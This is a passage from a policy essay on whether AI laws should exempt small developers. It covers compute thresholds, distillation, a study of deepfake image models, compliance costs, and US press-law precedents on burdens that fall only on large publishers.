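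The newest abilities are expensive to use at first but soon become cheap. AISI estimated that one long run against its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If hacking followed the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found for other skills, the $46 cost would fall to between $5 and $9 in a year. The best models available, however, became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, because they were larger and spent longer reasoning.

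The compute needed to train a model to a given ability is also falling, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The 60-fold estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers only how fast developers match an ability that someone has already reached. That is the relevant case for small releasers, who mostly match what others have done first.

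The table applies the three rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today. The university group can afford 10^24 operations, and the individual's $300 buys about 2 x 10^20. Chip prices stay constant in the calculation.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the university group could train it | Time until $300 would train it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 12 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 5.7 years |
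| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |

The last column is the least reliable. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the modern design for language models needed 6 times less compute than an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. A method that makes a $100 million run more efficient may do little for a $300 one. Much of the measured progress also comes from better data, which small developers may not have.

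Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed compute threshold soon misses abilities it once covered. *The Closing Window* adds that thresholds would stop working altogether if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single home graphics card.

### What distillation can copy

Distillation is one reason why followers need less compute. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen series, and the results in Epoch AI's essay show how much got through. ("Active parameters" are the weights that a model uses at each step.)

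| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's skill at mathematics but less than half of its teacher's score in science. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow skill by much more. This matters for laws about particular dangers, because a person who wants one ability doesn't need to copy the rest of the model.

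The data cost is modest. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1. If the teacher's developer charged $10 per million tokens, the data would cost $40,000, on top of the cost of training the student. The university group might get that money from a grant. The individual couldn't, but DeepSeek has already published the student models for anyone to download.

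Companies that want to copy a broader range of a model's abilities collect far more of its output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way.

Epoch AI doubts, however, that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, roughly what many Chinese and open-model developers face. A developer also needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training to produce strong reasoning across many tasks. And the leading companies can keep their best models to themselves or limit them to chosen customers, so that other developers can't copy them.

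### The deepfake models

The evidence so far is about what small releasers could do. The best count of what they have already done concerns images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute looked for downloadable versions of image generators that people had adapted to depict a particular real person.

By December 2024, Civitai, a site where people share image models, had 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. An initial check by researchers suggested that nearly all of them produced realistic images of identifiable people.

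Hawkins and colleagues studied 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image generator, from Civitai and the larger hosting site Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that about 2,080 depicted real people. Of these, 96 percent depicted women, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent. Most of the well-known targets were actresses and musicians, but more than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had Instagram tags, and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

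Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a home computer. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts had uploaded only one model, but a single user had uploaded 975. Users could tip the uploaders, and the tips for all these models came to about $1,500, or 4 cents a model. These people would fall far below any threshold for revenue, spending or compute in the laws described so far.

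Hawkins and colleagues relied on labels and, for good ethical reasons, did not generate any images, so their figures don't measure how many sexual images people made. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and well under 1 percent had an explicit tag. Uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, because the site banned sexual images of real people. The count also leaves out anything people shared privately. AI images have since become harder to recognise. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults correctly identified pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent for models released since 2025, where guessing would give about 50.

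The average uploader's models had about 5,300 downloads in total, far below the reach of a commercial service. A model built to depict one woman can still seriously harm her if a single classmate or former partner downloads it, so reach is the wrong measure for this kind of harm.

The study also gives good reason to look at larger releasers. Every model in the closely examined sample was a version of Stable Diffusion or Flux, both released by companies, and uploads of deepfake models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. But about 93 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions and 71 percent of the Flux versions were not deepfake models, so a heavy duty on everyone who modifies an image generator would fall mainly on harmless work. Bans on specific harmful tools, and duties on the sites that host them, would be better targeted.

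### How much does one more release add?

Small releasers can reasonably argue that they usually add little to what is already public. The harm of a release should be judged by comparing the world with it to the world without it. Modified open-weight models may lack their original makers' safeguards, but if thousands of them are already online, as Stokel-Walker found, one more gives a criminal almost nothing new. The university group can make much the same argument when better models are available for free.

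The strength of this defence depends on timing. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous new skill in January and open models would reach it in July anyway. Publishing an equivalent model in August would add very little, but publishing one in February would take away five months in which software companies could have used the closed model to find and fix flaws in their own software. AISI also treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and the 2026 figures imply that they have less of it than a year earlier.

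The defence is also much weaker for harms with a particular victim. The 34,440th deepfake model adds little to existing deepfake technology, but it may be the first model of the woman it depicts. A rule based only on whether an ability was already available would not account for the harm to her.

Open release also has benefits. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it and keep using it when a company would have withdrawn it, and safety researchers sometimes need the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and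 a hospital can't. Papadatos's point is strongest for the organisations with the fewest technical staff, which are also the least likely to use an open model to defend themselves.

### Which harms follow size

Accidental harm increases with the number of users, so for hosted models it tracks revenue fairly closely. If a fault in a chatbot harms one user in 100,000, it harms 1,000 people on a service with 100 million users and perhaps one on a service with 100,000. A large company's failures therefore deserve more attention even when its model is no worse than others.

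The danger from models used inside a developer grows with its spending and computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI. A company with that much compute can train models that nobody else has, run many copies of them and use them for months before any release. An individual who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no comparable power. The funded lab, with $2 billion and no customers, might have such power, although the American revenue tests exempt it from most duties.

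For the same reason, dangerous abilities tend to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best-performing models were mostly closed, even where open ones gave better value for money. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for watching the biggest spenders.

After that, the spread of an ability does not depend on the releaser's size. Once capable weights are public, anyone with an internet connection can pass them on, and a releaser's revenue or compute does not show whether it is careful or reckless. One more upload may add almost no harm, but a releaser that is the first to publish may cause most of it.

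Abuse of particular people is the harm that depends least on the releaser's size. Someone with a motive needs only a cheap model and a few photographs. A large company's only advantage in preventing this is that it can monitor its own service and ban the abuser.

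## What do exemptions for small developers do to costs and competition?

The usual argument for exempting small developers is that they are less able to afford compliance. Size is a good guide to what a developer can afford, even though it doesn't reliably predict how much harm the developer can do. Suppose a law costs every developer $2 million a year in lawyers, record-keeping and reports. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.01 percent of it. A company with $20 million in revenue would pay 10 percent, which could be its entire profit.

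### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of obeying a law doesn't grow with the firm, because a small firm has to read the same statute as a large one. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) reviewed studies of American regulation, most of which found that smaller firms had higher costs per unit of output. One estimated that firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60 percent more than larger firms did. Bradford warns against relying on any single study. A 1986 study of pollution control found no substantial advantage for large firms, but suggested that this might be because small firms already had exemptions.

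Estimates for frontier AI are rougher and mostly compare compliance with the cost of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance will cost a small fraction of what development costs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, less than the $139 million implied by the rental price used earlier. The $2 million bill is an assumption, but the table shows how differently it would affect the four releasers.

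| Releaser | Cost of its own computing, at the rental price used earlier | $2 million compared with that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | $694 million | 0.3% |
| Funded lab | $278 million | 0.7% |
| University group | $1.4 million | 144% |
| Individual | $300 | About 6,700 times as much |

The university group and the individual clearly couldn't afford this cost, but the American laws already don't cover them, even without a revenue test. The revenue test gives extra relief to the funded lab, which could easily afford the cost.

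A duty that makes a developer wait can cost far more than one that makes it write a report. If the lab spends its $2 billion evenly over three years, it spends about $1.8 million a day, so waiting a month for permission to release a model would use up $55 million, though some of that money would still pay for useful work on the next model. SB 53 requires reports but not approval, while Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

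### Bradford's test and Pierce's objection

Bradford asks whether applying a rule to small firms costs more than the harm it prevents. If so, lawmakers should exempt them, even if the rule is worthwhile for everyone else. In the simplest version of his model, a rule has a fixed cost, plus a variable cost and a benefit that both grow in proportion to size. The exemption should then cover every firm whose size is below

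fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit of size − variable cost per unit of size).

Suppose a safety rule costs each chatbot company $2 million a year plus 10 cents per user, and prevents 50 cents' worth of harm per user. The net benefit is 40 cents per user before counting the $2 million, so the rule is worth applying only to companies with more than 5 million users.

The legal scholar Richard Pierce argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Some evidence for this comes from workplace safety. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which noted higher rates of injury and death at smaller workplaces. Inspecting thousands of small workplaces is expensive, so agencies concentrate on large ones. RAND also suggested that medium-sized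 firms may be less safe than the smallest, where the owner is more likely to be on site.

Bradford replies that Pierce's argument justifies lowering the threshold but not removing it. If the rule prevented $1 of harm per user at small companies instead of 50 cents, the threshold would fall from 5 million users to about 2.2 million. Regulating a company with almost no users would still cost more than the harm it could prevent.

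That reply depends on the benefit shrinking to nothing as the firm does. This is true of a minimum-wage law, since a firm without employees can't underpay anyone, but not of a law on catastrophic risk that measures size by revenue, because the funded lab can release a dangerous model while it has no revenue. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Whatever the developer's revenue, a duty that costs $2 million would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by one in 500.

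Nobody has shown that a safety framework or an audit lowers the chance by that much. If they don't, the duty may waste the large company's money too, and the remedy would be to repeal or improve it. Bradford himself recommends measuring size by whatever increases the duty's benefit, or by a close proxy. For pollution, that is the quantity discharged. For accidents with a hosted chatbot, it might be the number of users, and for catastrophic misuse, it would be something closer to the model's abilities.

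Exemptions also create costs, because regulators have to check who qualifies and firms may reorganise to qualify. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2019) adds that an exemption can shift harmful activity towards exempt firms, which may then cause a larger share of the harm than before.

Bradford also argues that a rule can be right even if it drives small firms out of business. He imagines five firms that would each pay 100 to comply with a rule whose benefit is 90 per firm. If they merged at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350 and the rule would still bring a benefit of 450, so applying the rule and letting them merge is better than exempting them. Bradford counts any loss of competition as a cost of merging. There are already few frontier AI developers, so for them that cost could easily exceed the saving.

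### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on how firms react to size thresholds comes from France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees. A firm that reaches this size must form a works council, set up a profit-sharing scheme and negotiate with the Labour Ministry if it wants to downsize, among other duties. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these rules using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

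Garicano and colleagues started from a theory in which better-run firms grow larger. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly with size, forming a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. More firms than expected are just below the threshold and fewer are just above it, and the rest of the line is lower than it would otherwise be because even large firms employ somewhat fewer people. The researchers used the size of these distortions to measure how much firms will give up to avoid the rules, and calculated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

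The researchers put the total loss at 3.4 percent of France's GDP. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful*, the researchers' own plain-language account, reports that firms just below the threshold also lengthened working hours and hired more skilled staff, and that some split themselves into smaller companies. The firms held back at 49 employees were unusually productive, so limiting their growth hurt the whole economy.

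The loss would have been only 1.3 percent of GDP if French wages could fall freely, so most of the loss came from unemployment, which an AI law would hardly cause. The calculation also leaves out the rules' benefits. Wages showed no sharp break at 50 employees, which may mean that workers don't value the extra protection enough to accept lower pay for it, or that French wages are too rigid to fall even if they do.

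### $499 million and $501 million

Suppose two developers in California have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and one had revenue of $499 million last year while the other had $501 million. SB 53 requires both to produce release and incident reports. Only the second must also have a safety framework, report on internal use, and run an anonymous channel through which employees can raise concerns, and only the second faces the law's fines.

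If those extra duties cost $2 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar in revenue as profit, it needs another $10 million in revenue to make up the loss. It would therefore make more profit at $500 million in revenue than anywhere between $500 million and $510 million. A French manufacturer might stay at 49 employees for years, but an AI company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about ten days, so it would have little reason to stop growing to avoid it.

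Heavier duties might make it seem worthwhile for the company to turn down customers or postpone contracts to stay below the threshold. If crossing the threshold meant a delay that cost $50 million a year, the company would need $250 million in extra revenue to recover that amount. Even if it kept growing at the same rate, it would take about seven months to get from $500 million to $750 million.

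Splitting the company, as some French firms did, wouldn't help in California, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does too, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by another, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably read the definition more sensibly, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

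The period over which a law counts revenue also affects which developers face heavier duties, and when. Under SB 53, a developer heading for $501 million in annual revenue could postpone a $2 million sale from December to January and stay in the lower tier for another year. The FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month total, recalculated every month, so postponing a sale by a month delays the heavier duties by only about a month, which makes doing so nearly useless. Because the figure is a total rather than a yearly average, a lab that had spent $1 billion on AI, sold nothing for two years and then earned $60 million would exceed the $50 million threshold. An average of $50 million a year would require $150 million over the same period. The long window also means that one unusually good year counts against a developer for three years.

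### The dispute over SB 53's revenue threshold

*More on SB 53*, an Out of Control newsletter post written before the bill passed, makes the fullest case against the $500 million threshold. It objects that SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would immediately face the heavier duties, so the law gives them a reason to license another developer's model instead.

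The newsletter concedes that almost all of these companies would do that anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive and difficult. The distortion is therefore probably small. Total revenue is relevant if the threshold is meant to spare firms that can't afford a safety framework, since a hospital chain with $10 billion in revenue can pay for one even if its income comes from surgery. If the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, neither income from surgery nor income from selling AI is relevant.

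The newsletter's better objection is that a model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer because "a lean startup trained it". The newsletter considers the risks small and the law not worth its cost for companies of any size, but this objection matters more to people who think the risks are large. The newsletter attributes the exemption to political compromise and advises firms not to count on keeping it.

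It also warns that a threshold can help big buyers who pay smaller, exempt firms to do the regulated work. If the large company wanted a frontier model without the heavier duties, it could buy a minority stake in the funded lab, let the lab train the model and then license it cheaply. The lab would stay below the threshold because the investment isn't revenue and a stake without control doesn't make the two companies affiliates. The large company probably wouldn't do this to avoid $2 million of paperwork, but it might if the law could delay the model's release by months.

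Supporters of size tiers mainly answer that small firms need room to compete. The newsletter partly grants this, accepting that the exemption may stop SB 53 from protecting incumbents. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend its tiers the same way. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", and praised the bill for focusing on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI. That describes a compute threshold well, but the revenue test removes some of those companies from the heavier duties. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, spoke of "the largest developers and most advanced models" as if the two always went together, though the funded lab shows that they needn't.

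A better defence of SB 53 is that it still requires small developers of frontier models to report releases and incidents. The state can learn from these reports which small developers have such models, and the legislature can add duties if the models turn out to be dangerous. This is a reasonable approach for hosted models. It works less well if a small developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because they can't be recalled once others have copied them.

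### Do uniform duties protect the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often suspect that the leading companies want rules their rivals can't afford to follow. Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, made this argument about the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. It argues that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can staff a compliance department and keep a scarce assessor on retainer, but a lab of 12 engineers can't. It quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who said that a federal framework should target a few well-resourced laboratories and reduce the concentration of power. The newsletter urges Congress to turn that promise into terms a competitor could enforce.

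*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, offers evidence that regulation in general falls harder on small firms. It uses a database that counts the restrictions in federal regulations, by industry, over nearly five decades. When restrictions on an industry rose by 10 percent, the number of small firms in it fell by about 0.5 percent, while the number of large firms did not change significantly. The association was stronger when regulation grew rapidly for several years in a row, but it is still modest. If it held for larger changes, doubling the restrictions would go with a fall of about 3.5 percent in the number of small firms. The small firms in the data also have little in common with a start-up that can pay for a $139 million training run.

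The objection is weak against the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, which Amuse on X acknowledges is tiered. The Act requires only very large developers to use a licensed assessor, so the 12 engineers in the objection wouldn't need one. The objection would be strong against a law that applied the same duties to everyone who released a model, because the university group would have to stop publishing.

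The shortage of assessors is a more serious problem. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly audit from someone experienced in frontier model safety, and few people are. If the five biggest companies hired most of them, a challenger that had just crossed the $1 billion spending threshold might be unable to find an auditor within the 90 days the bill allows, even if it had the money. We may soon see whether this happens, because a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Amuse on X suggests that Congress require assessors to publish waiting times and consider letting developers take valid results from one assessor to another. Both measures would help new companies without giving them an exemption.

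Penalties can also favour the largest companies. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold, but 0.005 percent for the large company. A single fine might cost the large company less than a $2 million compliance bill. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the model's computing cost, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. At the same rental price, the large company could have owed $69 million for its model and the funded lab $28 million.

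A company's support for a bill is poor evidence of whom the bill will help, because an established company can gain from strict rules that its rivals can't meet or from lax rules that barely constrain it. Sacks thought Anthropic's draft bill would damage start-ups, while Hashim thought the bill's weak duties served Anthropic's business interests.

### Do exemptions give small rivals an unfair advantage?

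The opposite complaint is that an exempt developer can undercut competitors who have to pay for safety. The financial advantage is slight. A developer with $499 million in revenue that avoids a $2 million bill saves 0.4 percent of its revenue, which is trivial next to a large company's advantages in chips, data and customers. The time saved is worth more. If a large company has to spend two months testing and documenting a model and a well-funded exempt lab doesn't, the lab can release an equally capable model first and win customers who may never switch back.

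Whether that advantage is unfair depends on which duty the exemption removes. Exempting a start-up from writing a report that nobody would read does the public no harm, but exempting it from a test that would have found a dangerous ability puts strangers at risk. The money it saves is then in effect a subsidy from those strangers. The funded lab has the weakest claim to such a subsidy, since it has $2 billion and competes with the large company for the same researchers and eventually the same customers.

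Lawmakers can also make a duty cheaper for small firms without removing it. Bradford describes companies that design one standard pension plan and sell it to many small employers, who then share the fixed cost of meeting the pension rules. A regulator could similarly publish a model safety framework and a free set of basic tests. The funded lab would still have to run the tests and secure its weights, but it wouldn't have to pay lawyers to draft the paperwork from scratch.

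## Does press law give institutions different rules from individuals?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech, or of the press", and American lawyers have long argued about whether the words "or of the press" give news organisations any rights that other people lack. The Supreme Court has mostly held that they don't, so a blogger has much the same constitutional protection as a large newspaper. Many states give journalists extra privileges by statute, so courts have to decide who is a journalist. The Supreme Court has also struck down taxes that fell on only a few big newspapers. Those cases are the closest match for AI laws with size thresholds, because the taxes, like the AI laws, burdened a few large organisations and spared everyone else.

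### An industry or a technology

"The press" can mean an industry, such as newspapers and broadcasters, or a technology that anyone can use to reach the public. In *Freedom for the Press as an Industry*, Volokh (2012) examined how American lawyers and judges had used the phrase since the late 1700s and concluded that they meant the technology. On his reading, the Constitution protects someone who prints a single pamphlet as fully as an editor who publishes every day. Several Supreme Court justices, including Potter Stewart and William Douglas, have instead taken the phrase to mean the industry. After the law professor Randall Bezanson criticised the article, Volokh repeated in *Unradical* that press freedom had always covered occasional users of the technology as well as regular ones.

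Even if Volokh is right about the history, the press might need special rights now. The law professor Sonja West made that case in a talk recorded in *HLR Symposium, Panel 2* (2014). She pointed out that reporters have no special constitutional protection when police search a newsroom or when prosecutors treat the recipient of a leak as a criminal. The protection they do have depends on the branches of government they are supposed to hold to account. In an earlier article, *Awakening the Press Clause*, West suggested identifying the press by factors such as training or experience in journalism, regular publication and an established audience.

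A narrow definition of the press would let judges give the people it covers a strong right to refuse to name a source in court. If everyone with a social-media account had that right, instead of only a few thousand people, judges would have to weaken it or do without a great deal of evidence.

It is hard to find anything that only professional journalists do. West relies on two functions to set the press apart, gathering news for the public and checking the powerful. *The Press and Democratic Dialogue* objects that neither is unique to the press, since most of what newspapers report is information that other people gathered. A summary in Jones and West (2025), in *The Press and American Democracy*, sets a demanding test for special press rights. These rights must serve constitutional values that free speech alone does not, and those values must require a different kind of right. *What Is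 “The Press”?* (2025) proposes a compromise that would define the press by function, include anyone who tries to inform or persuade the public about the issues of the day, and leave courts to work out the details case by case.

Lawmakers who want to exempt universities or non-profits from an AI law face the same choice as in press law, between basing the exemption on an organization's credentials and basing it on its activity. New York's 2025 text combined the two by exempting universities only "to the extent" that they were doing academic research.

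### Who may refuse to name a source?

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether reporters could refuse to testify before a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to charge someone with a crime. Paul Branzburg had watched people turn marijuana into hashish and written about it for a Kentucky newspaper. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the First Amendment gave him no right to keep their names from a grand jury acting in good faith.

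Writing for the majority, Justice Byron White reasoned in part that a privilege for reporters would require judges to decide who was a reporter. He wrote that press freedom belonged to the "lonely pamphleteer" with carbon paper as much as to a big-city publisher with the latest equipment. Lecturers, pollsters, novelists and academic researchers also inform the public, and any of them could claim to rely on confidential sources. White added in a footnote that criminals might set up "sham" newspapers to shield themselves from grand jury inquiries, and that courts could not easily identify these newspapers as shams without judging what they printed.

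The Court left Congress and the states free to create a privilege by statute. Maryland had already done so in 1896, and most states now have a "shield law" of some kind. White's question about definitions came up again with the internet, and two state courts answered it differently.

When Apple tried to find out who had leaked its product plans to a website, a California appeals court applied the state's shield law to the site's operators, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court applies reporter's privilege to Web site operator* (2006). Apple had argued that the operators' work was not "legitimate" journalism, but the judges declined to decide what legitimate journalism was. The European Audiovisual Observatory warns against reading the case broadly, noting that the judges distinguished the operators from a casual visitor who posts on an open forum.

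In *Too Much Media v. Hale* (2011), New Jersey's highest court ruled that the state's shield law did not protect Shellee Hale, who had posted accusations about a software company on a message board and said she was investigating its industry. The law covered newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and "similar" means of publishing news, and the judges thought a message board was not similar enough, though they did not require credentials.

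The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because both courts looked at how the writer published and ignored the writer's employer and training. Hale might have had a better claim if she had published the same words on her own site. A rule based on how someone publishes is easy to apply but also easy to exploit, much as a developer can qualify for the EU's open-source exemption by changing a model's licence without changing the model.

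### Bloggers, corporations and the media exemption

Libel law does not have to define who counts as a journalist, because the same constitutional rules protect everybody. Crystal Cox, a blogger, accused a bankruptcy trustee and his firm of fraud. In *Obsidian Finance Group, LLC v. Cox*, a trial court awarded the trustee $1.5 million and the firm $1 million, according to Rallis. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial. It held that Cox's protection did not depend on whether she was a trained journalist, worked for a news organisation or tried to get both sides of a story.

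The court based its decision on the accusation and its target. *Bloggers = Media for First Amendment Libel Law Purposes* (2014), a Volokh Conspiracy post by Volokh, who represented Cox, sets out the resulting rules. Because Cox's post concerned a matter of public interest, the trustee had to prove at least that she had been negligent about whether it was true. To win damages without proving a specific loss, he had to prove that she knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Volokh thinks the reasoning extends to the rest of the First Amendment, but notes that it doesn't affect statutes that give the media extra protection.

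The Ninth Circuit relied partly on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on election spending by corporations and unions. The majority wrote that the institutional press has no constitutional privilege beyond that of other speakers, and Jotwell quotes this passage as an obstacle to West's side of the debate. The majority also objected to the ban's exemption for media companies, which let a conglomerate comment on a candidate only if it owned a media business such as a television station, even if its political interests were the same as those of a conglomerate without one.

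*Citizens United* is a better comparison for AI law than the shield-law cases. Branzburg wanted a privilege that ordinary witnesses lacked, whereas the media exemption in *Citizens United* freed some speakers from a burden that others bore. An AI law that exempted non-profits would also free some releasers from a burden that others bore. But the media exemption determined who could speak about candidates before an election, and American courts protect such speech most strongly. A judge would have less reason to worry about an exemption from filing a report on a model's training.

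### Minnesota's tax on ink and paper

The leading case on burdens that fall only on large publishers is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota had exempted newspapers and magazines from its sales tax since 1967. In 1971 it kept that exemption but started to tax the ink and paper that publishers used. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each publication used per year, which saved $4,000 a year for any publication that used at least that much.

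Very few publishers paid the tax because of the exemption. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, 11 publishers owed tax on 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers in 1974. The state collected $893,355, of which the Star Tribune company paid $608,634, or 68 percent. At the 4 percent tax rate, that implies the company used more than $15 million worth of ink and paper. The following year, 13 publishers owed tax on 16 of 374 papers, and the Star Tribune again paid about two-thirds of the total. The company sued for a refund.

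The Court struck down the tax partly because Minnesota had singled out the press, since it taxed no other materials that went into goods for later retail sale. A tax on every business would risk angering all of them before the next election, so a government can more easily threaten newspapers with a tax that only they pay. The Court did not accept that the tax was harmless if it cost publishers no more than an ordinary sales tax, because it thought that judges were bad at such comparisons and that the state could raise a special tax later.

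Justice William Rehnquist, the only justice who would have upheld the tax, estimated that an ordinary sales tax would have cost the Star Tribune about three times as much in 1974. If he was right, the Court struck down a tax that favoured the company.

The other reason was the $100,000 exemption. Minnesota argued that it was fair because large papers placed a greater burden on society and could more easily afford the tax. The Court doubted this, since the state had created no similar exemption for small businesses outside the press. Because so few publishers paid, the tax looked more like a penalty for the largest papers than help for the smallest. Justice White, who disagreed with other parts of the opinion, thought this alone was enough to decide the case.

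The Court did not need evidence that Minnesota's legislators meant to punish anyone, and it found none. It was worried about taxes like the one Louisiana imposed in the 1930s, which took 2 percent of advertising income, but only from newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. The tax covered 13 of at least 124 publishers. All but one of the large papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, and he and the governor called the tax "a tax on lying" in a circular. The Court struck it down in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936).

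Supporters of size tiers in AI law usually make Minnesota's two arguments, that big developers can do more damage and that they can afford to comply. The second argument is stronger for AI because American law already exempts small firms from many rules, including the injury-log and federal wage rules described earlier. A state could therefore show that it hadn't invented its concern for small businesses to fit one industry. It would still have to explain why its threshold measured the damage a developer could do, and the example of the funded lab makes that hard for a revenue threshold.

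### When may a law single out large speakers?

The Court has since allowed many burdens that fall on only some speakers. Arkansas extended its general sales tax to cable television while leaving newspapers and magazines exempt, and in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991) the Court found no First Amendment violation. Arkansas taxed about 100 cable companies like most other businesses, and nothing suggested that it wanted to suppress ideas.

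In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, the Court also upheld a federal rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. The rule exempted the smallest cable systems. The majority accepted that cable companies could be treated differently from other media because they controlled which channels reached a subscriber's home.

| Burden | Who had to bear it | What happened in court |
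|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's tax on newspaper advertising | 13 of at least 124 publishers | Supreme Court struck it down in 1936 |
| Minnesota's tax on ink and paper | 11 publishers in 1974, with 14 of 388 papers | Supreme Court struck it down in 1983 |
| Arkansas's sales tax on cable television | About 100 cable companies, but no newspapers or magazines | Supreme Court allowed it in 1991 |
| Federal duty to carry local stations | Cable systems with more than 300 subscribers | Supreme Court upheld it in 1997 |
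| Texas's limits on removing social-media posts | Platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users | Supreme Court returned the case to lower courts in 2024 |
| Federal law forcing a sale or ban of TikTok | TikTok by name, and some other foreign-controlled apps with over 1 million monthly users | Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 |

Texas's law barred large platforms from removing posts for the views they expressed. The trial judge found the size threshold suspicious, partly because legislators had rejected a lower one that might have covered smaller platforms popular with conservatives. An appeals court disagreed and accepted that the largest platforms posed a distinct problem because so much public debate took place on them. Florida's similar law set its threshold at either $100 million in yearly revenue or 100 million monthly users worldwide. Another appeals court blocked most of that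 law, mainly because it interfered with the platforms' editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the size thresholds were lawful.

TikTok's lawyers relied on *Minneapolis Star* and lost, even though Congress had named the company in the statute. The Court held that TikTok's situation justified special treatment, because a foreign adversary could use its control of the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. A law can therefore single out even one company if the government can identify a relevant difference between that company and others.

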